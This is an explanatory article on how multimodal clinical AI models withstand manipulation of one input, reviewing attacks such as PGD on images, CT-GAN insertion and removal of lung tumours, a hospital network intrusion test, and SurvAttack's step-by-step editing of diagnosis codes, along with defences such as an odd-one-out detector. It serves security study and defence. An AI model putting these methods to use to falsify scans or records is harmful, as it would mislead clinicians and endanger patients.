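# Robustness of multimodal clinical AI to manipulation of a single input channel

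## How clinical models combine several inputs, and what attacking one of them means

A multimodal clinical model is a machine-learning model that makes one prediction about a patient from several kinds of data, such as a chest X-ray, laboratory values, clinical notes and the coded entries of an electronic health record. Each kind of data is called a modality, or channel. A model is robust to manipulation of a single channel to the extent that its prediction stays correct when someone deliberately alters that channel and leaves the others intact. Scans, laboratory results and notes usually reach the model through different systems and people, so someone who can change one of them may be unable to change the others.

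Developers combine channels because doctors interpret scans alongside other patient data. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a certain shadow on an X-ray, which points to pneumonia in a patient with fever and a high white-cell count but may otherwise mean a collapsed part of the lung, fluid or cancer. Across the 17 studies in the review, models that joined scans with other patient data generally beat single-channel models, by 0.02 to 0.16 in AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one).

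Later work also found gains from combining inputs, though smaller ones on average. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, reviewed 86 intensive-care studies and reported a mean relative gain of 4.4%. Performance also depends on how the inputs are combined. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) compared two models that used the same X-rays and record data but combined them differently. One reached an AUROC of 77.61 (out of 100) and the other 83.33. All these figures come from unaltered inputs.

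### Where the channels meet

A clinical model might have three inputs, such as a chest X-ray, a panel of laboratory values and data from the patient's record. An encoder, usually a neural network of its own, first turns each input into a list of numbers called its features. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) describes an intensive-care model with this design. One encoder condenses a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray, another condenses hourly measurements and medications, and a language model condenses the notes. Each input becomes a vector of 256 numbers.

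Fusion is the step that combines the channels. Early fusion joins their features and passes them to one classifier, while late fusion uses a separate classifier for each channel and combines only the predictions. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) describes both for a group of Swedish cancer patients. For early fusion, the developers averaged each patient's laboratory and medication series over time, added fixed facts about the patient, and trained one classifier on the resulting table. They left out the text because it did not fit in a table. For late fusion, they averaged the predictions of the best classifier for each channel, giving more weight to channels that had scored better on validation data.

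They also built an intermediate form by cutting the output layer off each channel's trained network, joining the internal features, training new layers on top and then retraining the whole network. Huang and colleagues call this joint fusion and distinguish it from early fusion by its training, in which the error signal flows back into the encoders. The difference matters little to someone attacking a finished model, because in both designs a single classifier receives features from all channels at once, so "early fusion" can refer to both.

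Fusion labels in the literature are unreliable. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) presents MedFuse, a network that joins X-ray features with record time series, as early fusion, while Hooman and colleagues list the same network under joint fusion. A review of ear-infection models, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, mentions a study that calls its method "late fusion" although it operates on learned features. It is safer to classify a model by what it joins than by what its developers call it. Of the 86 intensive-care studies, 54 used intermediate fusion, 14 early and 9 late, so at least 68 joined features in some way.

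Alfattni (2026) writes in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that late fusion captures fewer fine-grained interactions between channels than feature-level fusion, but is modular, easier to audit and sometimes able to cope with a missing input. Feature-level fusion can learn, for instance, that a patch of the X-ray matters more when the patient has a certain history. Alfattni also asks developers to report performance when inputs are missing or contradict each other, though this does not test for deliberate alteration.

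The simplest way to combine separate predictions is to add their logits, the scores that classifiers usually compute before they report a probability. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a probability of one half, positive values favour disease and negative values favour health. Adding logits multiplies the odds, which is what probability theory would prescribe if the channels carried independent evidence about the disease, apart from a correction for counting the base rate more than once. Many early-fusion models also contain such a sum. If the last step is a single linear layer over the joined features, its score splits exactly into one term per channel. Deeper classifiers let the channels interact, so a sum describes them only roughly.

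### The attack on one channel

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, give the definition that fits the problem. They worked on driving scenes, kitchen videos and sentiment analysis, but nothing in the definition depends on the field. For a model f with k channels x₁ to x_k and a true answer y, an attack on channel i looks for the change δ that achieves

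max L( f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the truth. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Channels other than i keep their original values, but the attacker may know those values, since the best δ depends on all of the patient's inputs. Averaging this worst-case loss over many patients and comparing it with the average loss on unaltered inputs shows how sensitive the model is to changes in channel i.

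The meaning of ε depends on the channel. Yang and colleagues let each pixel in a video frame change by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels (ε = 8/256), and for text they allowed one word per sentence to be replaced. These limits cannot be compared directly. Laboratory panels add a further problem, because a change of one unit is trivial for some tests and alarming for others. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the channels on one scale by attacking the features after the encoder and setting each channel's budget as a fixed fraction of the size of its features. However, there might not be any real X-ray or blood result that would produce the altered features. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that getting from altered features back to a feasible input is a known difficulty in computer security.

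Finding the best δ exactly is usually impossible for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. Yang and colleagues used ten steps. A successful PGD attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that budget. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM but may miss the strongest, so a model that withstands it may still fail under a better search.

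For a single small step, Zhang and colleagues approximate the rise in loss from attacking one channel as the attack strength times the size of that channel's features times the size of the gradient with respect to them. A channel is therefore dangerous when small changes to it change the prediction sharply, and it may not be the channel a doctor would consider most informative.

### A worked example

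Suppose a sick patient has a logit of +2 from the X-ray, +1.5 from the laboratory values and +1 from the record. The sum is 4.5, which gives odds of about 90 to 1 and a probability of disease of 0.99. An attacker then alters the X-ray so that its logit falls to −6. The other two channels still indicate disease, but the sum falls to −3.5 and the probability to 0.03.

Many pixel changes, each too small to see, can add up to a logit shift as large as 8 points. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If taking one pixel from black to white moved the logit by only 0.005 on average, and the effects simply added up, then moving every pixel by 8/256 of that range in the harmful direction would shift the logit by about 7.8. The figure of 0.005 is an assumption for illustration, and real networks are not linear.

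Averaging the three probabilities gives a different result. Before the attack they are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.73, and their average is 0.81. The attack reduces the X-ray's probability almost to zero, which lowers the average to 0.52. Even a probability of exactly zero would leave the average at 0.52, because the X-ray counts for only a third of it. With a cut-off of 0.5, no alteration of this patient's X-ray can reverse the decision.

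However, the average only narrowly stays above one half. Once the X-ray's probability is close to zero, the other two probabilities must add up to more than 1.5, and here they add up to 1.55. For a patient with weaker evidence, say +0.5 from the laboratory and +0.3 from the record, the attack would lower the average from 0.69 to 0.40 and flip the prediction. It would also flip the first patient's prediction if the hospital had set its alarm threshold at 0.6.

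The cap also limits the effect of a true X-ray exactly as much as that of a false one. For example, a patient's unaltered X-ray may strongly show disease, at +6, while the laboratory values and record lean towards health, at −1.5 and −1. The sum gives 0.97, which is right, but the average gives 0.48 and misses the case.

Not every kind of late fusion has this cap. In a weighted average, a channel can move the result by at most its own weight, so a heavily weighted channel is still an attractive target. Huang and colleagues also list majority voting and a second classifier trained on the separate predictions. With three voters, one false vote decides the result only when the other two disagree. The second classifier may rely heavily on one of the predictions, depending on its training data.

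### Noise, missing data and poisoned training data

The same patient example shows how an attack differs from the ordinary faults that developers test more often. A poor exposure might weaken the X-ray's logit to +1, or the X-ray might be missing, so that the model uses only the two remaining channels.

| State of the X-ray | X-ray logit | Probability from the sum | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
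| Intact | +2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Noisy | +1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Missing | none | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Attacked | −6 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Noise may push a prediction the wrong way, but unlike an attack, it is not chosen to do the most harm. Good results with missing inputs do not carry over to altered ones, because a missing channel removes evidence, while an attacked channel supplies evidence for the wrong answer and the model goes on using it.

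Hooman and colleagues tested their model with missing inputs. When they masked the notes, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.61 to 0.12 for acute cerebrovascular disease. Masking the X-ray lowered it only to 0.60. This suggests that false notes could do great harm to this prediction. It is much weaker evidence about false X-rays, because small changes to an input that adds little when intact might still change the prediction sharply.

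NIST distinguishes poisoning attacks, in which someone inserts or modifies training examples, from evasion attacks, which alter the input of a finished model. A single-channel attack, as the formula defines it, is an evasion attack because it changes only the patient's data and not the model's parameters. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and must later add it to the input.

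### What the attacker knows and controls

A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, but that is often enough to attack the model. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to alter an input, and submit that input to the real target, where it frequently works too. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know the model's design but not its parameters.

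An adaptive attacker also knows the defence. If a hospital's model gives less weight to channels it estimates to be unreliable, or excludes a channel that looks abnormal, the attacker searches for a change that both makes the diagnosis wrong and gets past the safeguard. NIST includes adaptive attacks in the white-box setting and asks for defences to be tested against them, because past defences have looked strong against weak attackers and later failed.

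White-box tests measure the worst case and do not forecast what criminals will do. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

The likely attackers in medicine differ in what they can access. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes them. Patients supply some of their own data, especially in telemedicine, and may want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians can query the model and control its inputs, and a dishonest one could use that to bill for needless treatment. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but little access, so they would probably need an accomplice.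 Criminals can exploit weaknesses in the systems that store scans. The single-channel assumption therefore fits some of these attackers much better than others. An intruder in the image archive may be confined to images, while a clinician at the bedside could alter the notes and the medication list together.

Chang and colleagues also found that 41.1% of the studies they surveyed dealt with diagnosis from images and about 2% with predicting disease risk, so the image channel has been studied far more than the others.

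### Redundancy or more places to attack

Adding input channels could make a model more robust or easier to attack. Yang and colleagues argue that a model with redundant inputs should be able to get the answer from the channels that remain intact, and that several channels seldom fail at once, particularly when their sensors are independent. Zhang and colleagues start from the concern that every added channel enlarges the attack surface. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, likewise warns that an attack can target any modality.

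In the example, an attacker facing a model that uses only the X-ray has to lower the logit by more than 2 to reverse the diagnosis. Adding the laboratory values and the record raises that threshold to 4.5, which is real protection if the attacker can make only small changes. But the attacker can now also alter the laboratory values or the record, and needs only one channel where a small change lowers the logit that far. Such a channel may well exist. When Zhang and colleagues applied PGD to the features of one channel at a time, on datasets of speech and humour, attacks of the same strength did very different amounts of damage depending on the channel.

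NIST lists the resilience of multimodal models as an open challenge. Some of the papers it cites show that these models are somewhat resilient. Others show them failing, but the attacks in those papers target all channels at once.

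## Altered CT scans, laboratory values and diagnosis codes

Researchers have falsified CT scans, laboratory values and diagnosis codes well enough to make clinical models err. The studies in this section tested their attacks only on models that read images alone or record data alone. The results therefore show how far an attacker can falsify one input, but not how much the intact inputs would help a multimodal model.

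### CT scans with cancer added or removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. A CT scan is a three-dimensional image, and a lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels). The software changes only a small part of the scan. It picks a location, cuts out a cube of tissue around it and blanks the centre of the cube. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then fills in the blank. In a GAN, one neural network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other makes the images realistic. Finally, the software adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

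The researchers trained two such networks on nodules from 888 public scans. One was trained only on nodules of 10 to 16 mm, so it always fills the gap with a large nodule that suggests cancer. The other was trained only on benign nodules under 3 mm and fills the gap with almost healthy tissue. Both take the surrounding anatomy into account, which mattered because a cruder method, pasting ready-made tumours into scans, failed. A radiologist shown ten such scans recognised all ten as fakes, but also mistook three of ten genuine tumours for fakes.

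Unlike PGD, CT-GAN alters scans without using the diagnostic model, and its changes are large enough to see. The added nodules measured 14 mm on average. A limit on how much each pixel may change would not describe this attack. The altered scan looks like a real scan of someone with a different diagnosis, so it can deceive people as well as software.

In a first trial, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancer, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancer removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the 20 untouched scans, so poor reading does not explain the result. They thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate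 surgery or a biopsy.

A lung-cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition did no better, finding cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missing it in 26 of the 30 scans with nodules removed. These counts come from the paper's results table. The text has higher success rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, and a claim that the attack fooled the software every time. By any of these figures, the attack fooled the model in most cases.

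The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the false and missing nodules in 20 further scans. The warning helped with added nodules, though the radiologists still mistook them for real ones in 60% or 70% of cases (the paper gives both figures). It hardly helped with removed nodules, where the attack still worked about 90% of the time. This may be because a removed nodule, unlike an added one, leaves nothing obvious to inspect. Only ten of these scans were altered, so the percentages are rough.

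With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. They entered the radiology department, attached a small device to the internal network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way to the image archive. They could read the scan because the hospital did not effectively encrypt data on that route. The archive software's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the team that its hospitals did not enable encryption.

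The test showed that someone with brief physical access to one hospital could change images before any doctor or model saw them. It involved no patient and no diagnostic model, and a test at one hospital cannot show how common the weakness is. Within ten minutes the device also picked up the login details of more than 27 staff, so the same intruder might have been able to reach other systems, which casts doubt on the assumption that only one channel is manipulated. The standard format for medical images allows a scanner to sign each scan digitally, which would reveal later changes, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any image archive use this feature.

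Images can also be altered invisibly. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues used PGD to attack three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The classifiers were between 88% and 95% accurate on unaltered images. White-box attacks reduced accuracy to zero for all three. Black-box attacks, prepared on a separately trained model of the same design, reduced it to 0.01% for retinal photographs, 15.1% for X-rays and 37.9% for skin photographs. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches from genuine images of the opposite class, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from the optimisation rather than the presence of something odd in the image.

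### Laboratory values, and what counts as a small change

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, carried out an early attack on record data. Their target was a neural network that read 19 vital signs and laboratory values, hour by hour over 48 hours, and predicted whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. It had an AUROC of 0.91. The attack was white-box. For a patient's table of values X, it looked for an altered table X̃ that minimises

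max{ Z_old(X̃) − Z_new(X̃), 0 } + λ · Σ |X̃ − X|.

Z_old and Z_new are the logits of the model's original prediction and the attacker's target prediction. The first term shrinks to zero as the gap between the two logits closes. The second term adds up the sizes of all changes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer altered values, but each usually has to change more.

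Changing about 3% of the entries made the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted to survive. With 19 measurements over 48 hours, that is about 27 of 912 entries. No entry changed by more than 15% of the range for that measurement. The reverse attack, making the model predict survival for a patient who would die, was harder. Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to identify the measurements where an error would do most harm, so that staff could take more care with them, rather than to warn about attackers.

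The study still helps explain why "small" means something different for a medical record than for an image. Sun and colleagues argue that tiny changes everywhere, like those PGD makes in an image, are a poor fit for a medical record because together they could look like a disease the patient never had. They therefore preferred a few larger changes.

The size of each change also has a medical meaning. If the potassium values in a database ran from 2.5 to 6.0 mmol/L (a range assumed for illustration), 15% of the range would be about 0.5 mmol/L, enough to move a patient from 4.8, which is normal, to 5.3, which most laboratories would flag as high. Single pixels have no such thresholds. However, a model's sensitivity to a value may not match how much that value would worry a doctor. When the attack changed predictions from survival to death, sodium ranked first of 19 in susceptibility and potassium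 tenth. In the other direction, sodium ranked second and potassium fourteenth.

Related tests must also agree with each other. The acidity of the blood (pH) depends on bicarbonate and on the pressure of carbon dioxide, PaCO₂:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( HCO₃ / (0.03 × PaCO₂) ).

Typical values of 24 for bicarbonate and 40 for PaCO₂ give a pH of 7.40. If an attacker raises PaCO₂ alone to 50, the pH should be 7.30, so a record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. The attack by Sun and colleagues treats the three values as independent. PaCO₂ and bicarbonate were the second and third most susceptible measurements in patients predicted to survive, so a simple consistency check might catch some of the more effective edits. An attacker could avoid the check by changing all three values together, but this would take more edits.

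Timing is another constraint, because laboratories do not usually measure a patient's potassium every hour. Sun and colleagues filled the missing hours with averages, and their attack could then change each hourly entry separately, including the filled-in ones. A real attacker would have to falsify actual results, and the averaging would spread each false result to other hours. The 3% figure therefore cannot be converted directly into a number of falsified blood tests.

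### Diagnosis and drug codes

A code is either in the record or not, so the smallest possible change is adding or removing one diagnosis or prescription. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used a white-box method to extend attacks to records that cover a patient's history over time. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) then presented *MedAttacker*, which they describe as the first black-box attack on health risk prediction. They considered black-box attacks more realistic because developers mostly train such models on private data and offer them as cloud services.

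Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked survival models, which predict how long it will take until an event occurs and so rank patients by urgency. The event here was acute kidney injury. The attack is black-box, and all it needs from the model is the predicted times. The attack on one patient proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker removes one code at a time and notes how much the predicted time changes.
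2. For each existing code, the attacker looks for codes to add from the same group in the standard classification. Only those that commonly occur together with the existing code qualify (a conditional probability above 0.75). This excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the classification but almost never occur in the same patient.
3. Each possible edit receives the score h = ΔF · exp(λS). ΔF is the change in predicted time and S is the similarity between the original and the edited record. A separate neural network turns both records into vectors to measure S, and λ sets how heavily similarity counts.
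4. The attacker applies the edits in order of their scores, considers a replacement wherever the plan was to remove a code, and keeps only changes that push the prediction the right way. The attack ends when the prediction reaches its target or when similarity would fall below 0.90.

The main outcome measure is the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked four models using data from 3,549 patients. The time of the kidney injury was known for 565 of them, and no injury had been observed in the others.

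| Survival model | All patients, unaltered | All patients, random edits | All patients, SurvAttack | Known times only, unaltered | Known times only, SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

An index near zero means that the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. This required coordinating edits across the whole group. The attack first shortened the predicted times of patients without an observed injury, then worked through the others in order of their true times. So although the attack is black-box with respect to the model, the attacker must be able to edit thousands of records and know how urgent each case really is.

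Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suppose that an attacker could learn the true urgency from early medical judgement or an earlier analysis. They compare this situation to the test on patients with known times, where two of the four models lost much less performance, although both had started close to chance.

It is also doubtful that the edits are small. In the paper's worked case, the attack removed 2 of a patient's 44 codes, replaced 4 and added 5, which lowered the predicted time from 6.0 to 4.3. These changes amount to a quarter of the patient's codes, yet the similarity score was still 0.96, well above the lower limit. Across all attacks, the method added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis.

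A doctor is unlikely to consider a heart attack a subtle change to a patient's history. The network that measures similarity learned its features by predicting survival, so it captures what matters for that task and may miss changes that a clinician would find odd. The paper does not report that clinicians checked the altered records. SurvAttack is good evidence that these models depend heavily on their codes, but weaker evidence that the altered records would go unnoticed.

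### What intact channels might contradict

A false diagnosis code for a heart attack should be easier to detect with a model that has several inputs. A real heart attack usually leaves traces in blood tests, the electrocardiogram and the notes, and a fused model may have learned to associate the code with those traces. It may equally have learned to rely on the code alone, if the code was reliable in its training data. None of the studies here can show which is true, because their models did not read the other inputs.

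Intact channels would probably help less against a false CT scan. Mirsky and colleagues point out that some lesions do not show up in other tests and that doctors sometimes treat patients based on the scan alone. For such lesions, the laboratory values in the previous section's logit example would contribute close to zero, and the sum would depend almost entirely on the altered scan. The protection other channels offer therefore depends on the disease as well as the fusion method.

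The record attacks do not fully meet the single-channel definition either. Sun and colleagues let their attack change both vital signs and laboratory values, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues changed both diagnoses and prescriptions. An attacker with access only to the laboratory system could change fewer entries than Sun and colleagues allowed, so their result may overstate what that attacker could do.

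### Who would do this, and how

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, outlines why parties in health care might want to deceive a model. The argument is mostly about money. The 2018 preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. American hospitals and doctors are often paid according to the diagnosis codes they submit, and some practice upcoding, which means choosing codes that pay more than the case justifies.

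Upcoding is not always fraud. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, writes that recording a condition the patient never had is certainly fraudulent, but that the US agency in charge of Medicare allows additional diagnoses that make a patient more expensive to treat. The review *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a fraudulent case in which a patient came for a tetanus booster and the visit was recorded as back pain, which the patient denied having.

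Finlayson's group argues in the preprint that upcoding can already be considered an adversarial attack on the algorithms that decide payments. This stretches the term, because people who upcode are usually exploiting payment rules rather than targeting a particular diagnostic model. But a clinical model that reads diagnosis codes would still receive the false back pain diagnosis. Upcoding may be the most common way for false data to reach one channel while the others stay intact, even if nobody has optimised the data to cause a wrong prediction.

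A considerable number of people have both motive and access. Chang and colleagues mention a US prosecution of 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. But financial incentives do not always change diagnostic coding much. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* found that a change of 20 percentage points in the share of Norwegian hospital funding tied to activity altered coding only marginally. It also cites earlier work that found substantial upcoding for pneumonia, so the motive probably varies with the payment system and the disease.

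Clinicians and coding staff write the codes and notes as part of their job, so they can alter them without breaking into a system. Images are harder to access without an insider's help, although an industry report that Mirsky and colleagues cite attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders. Outside attackers might want to extort money, harm a particular person, or influence an election by giving a candidate a false cancer diagnosis.

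According to Chang and colleagues, a supplier that hosts a hospital's model may control the training data or even the model itself. Such a supplier would have little reason to falsify one patient's scan, because it could change the model instead.

Finlayson's group also describes several hypothetical cases. If an insurer required a model to confirm that a skin lesion needs surgery, a dishonest dermatologist could add invisible noise to the photographs. A drug company could alter scans if a regulator used a model to measure tumours in a trial. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds diabetic eye disease could alter mildly positive images to avoid paying. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* adds that a few well-chosen synonyms in written notes may be enough to fool a model that estimates a patient's opioid risk.

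### How realistic the threat is

The main objection is that hardly anyone has documented such an attack on a clinical model in use. Finlayson and colleagues on the *Science* article wrote in 2019 that they knew of none in health care, Cosmos reported in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

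These statements are old, and there was little to attack at the time. The US regulator approved the first algorithm that makes a diagnosis from images without a clinician only in April 2018. More recent warnings also describe possible attackers rather than observed ones. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in 2025, names drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might exploit such models. The researchers manipulated the models into recommending ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. However, the study's two methods alter the model's instructions or its training, not the patient's data.

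A second objection is that it is easier to enter a false diagnosis in the record, as people did long before hospitals used AI. Finlayson's group replies that easier methods may also be easier to catch. X-rays and photographs of the retina are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could notice if a doctor submitted another patient's image, but an image altered with invisible noise is still recognizably the patient's own. Similarly, a dishonest biller could select codes that are each true but together lead to an unusually high payment. SurvAttack does not show this, because it adds diagnoses that the patient never had.

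The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a model controls access to the money or treatment the attacker wants. If an insurer pays only when a model agrees, the attacker has a reason to fool that particular model, and invisible changes become attractive because a human reviewer would see nothing wrong. If a doctor decides, the attacker has to convince the doctor, and an altered scan of the CT-GAN kind is the greater danger. The US health department (HHS) briefed the health sector on this danger within months, in *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019).

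The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the first CT-GAN trial, no radiologist suspected manipulation, and only one noticed anything odd, some noise where a nodule had been removed. In a hospital, a successful attack would probably be recorded as an ordinary misdiagnosis unless someone compared the scan with an unaltered copy.

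## Three-input models attacked through one input

Only a test on a model that takes several inputs can show whether the intact inputs protect it when one is manipulated. The first such tests used street scenes and videos, and all the evidence in this section comes from outside medicine. However, much of it concerns optimised attacks, which are rarer in medical studies of combined inputs.

### Early tests with two inputs

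Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain why overlapping inputs may fail to protect a model. They consider a linear model with two inputs that each carry some unique and some shared information. The model can take the shared information from either input or both, with weights g₁ and g₂. If the correct total weight is β₃, any split with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ predicts perfectly on clean data, so accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal an uneven split. But if nearly all the weight falls on the second input, an error in that input passes almost fully into the prediction, while the same error in the first has little effect. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) also links vulnerability to a model's preference for one channel.

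As a remedy, Kim and Ghosh added noise to one input at a time during training and updated the model on whichever case gave the largest loss. They tested this on a car detector that reads camera images and laser scans. Without this training, noise on the more sensitive input lowered average precision (a detection score out of 100) from 76 to 47. With it, the score under noise was 72. The noise was random, and they left testing deliberate attacks to later work.

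Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a model that labels each pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal image. They used PGD with a budget of 20 out of 255 brightness levels. The model's score fell to 37% of its clean value when they attacked only the colour image, and to 41% when they attacked only the thermal image. It fell to 28% when they attacked both, so leaving one image intact prevented little of the damage.

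When a model has only two inputs, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Adding a third could identify the wrong one, because the two intact inputs should agree with each other.

### Three tasks, attacked one channel at a time

Yang and colleagues, whose definition of a single-channel attack appears in the first section, tested such attacks on three-input models. Their paper, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2021, covers three tasks.

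| Task | Channels | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the action in a kitchen video, as one of 126 verbs plus one of 331 nouns | Video frames, motion between frames, sound | 8/256 for frames and motion, 0.8 for the sound spectrogram |
| Finding cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a street scene | Colour image, depth from a laser scanner, depth from stereo cameras | 16/256 for each |
| Judging whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative | Video, sound, text | 8/256 for video, 0.8 for sound, one replaced word per sentence for text |

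The text attack replaced the words that mattered most to the prediction. All other attacks used ten steps of PGD with full knowledge of the model. When a model had a defence, the attack was adaptive and computed gradients through the defence as well.

The kitchen videos gave the clearest result. The figures are the percentage of clips in which the model identified both the verb and the noun correctly.

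| Fusion method | Unaltered | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaged logits | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, robust training | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gated fusion, robust training | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out method | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Oracle | not applicable | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

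The oracle is a separate model that uses only the two intact channels, representing a defence that always identifies the channel the attacker changed. It was correct on 22% to 26% of clips, so the intact channels still held enough information to answer those clips correctly, but the ordinary models got none of them right.

The failure of averaged logits fits the worked example in the first section, where one channel could lower the sum without limit. Averaging probabilities would have limited each channel's effect, but Yang and colleagues did not try it for this task. Even with that limit, an altered channel that puts all its probability on one wrong verb could outweigh two unsure intact channels. Averaging logits kept the right verb among the model's five best guesses in 48% to 64% of attacked clips, compared with 21% to 25% for joined features. That might help a person who reviews a ranked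 list, but not a system that acts on the first entry.

The attacker did not need to know much about how the model combines its inputs. In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier on a single channel, using the same encoder as the full model, and optimised the attack against this classifier alone. When they gave the altered input to the full model together with the intact ones, accuracy was still no higher than 0.5% for either undefended model. In medicine, this would matter most for models built on publicly available encoders, since an attacker could download the encoder and would not need the patient's other data.

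On street scenes, the same attacks did nearly as much harm to undefended models, but the defence worked much better. With joined features, average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 14.3 when the attack hit the colour image, to 1.6 when it hit laser depth and to 3.6 when it hit stereo depth. The odd-one-out method kept average precision between 85.1 and 89.8, close to the oracle's 90.4 to 93.2. Gated fusion kept it between 41.6 and 57.2.

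In the sentiment task, replacing one word per sentence lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, worse than guessing between two answers. The odd-one-out method raised accuracy to 66.1%, compared with 69.8% for the oracle. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to an attack on clinical notes, although opinions in film reviews may depend more on single words than diagnoses do.

### How the odd-one-out method works

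The method adds a detector to an existing model and replaces its fusion step. For three channels, it works as follows:

1. The model's original encoders turn each input into features, z₁, z₂ and z₃.
2. The detector, a small neural network, reads all the features together and outputs four probabilities. Three of them are the probabilities that channel 1, 2 or 3 is the altered one, and the last is the probability that all channels are intact.
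3. Four small networks, called experts, each fuse the features in a different way. Three of them leave out one channel each, and the fourth uses everything. With k channels there are k+1 experts.
4. The model adds up the experts' outputs, weighting each by the matching probability from the detector, and makes its prediction from the result.

In symbols, with o for the detector and eᵢ for the experts, the fused features are

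z_out = Σ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z), summed over i = 1 to k+1.

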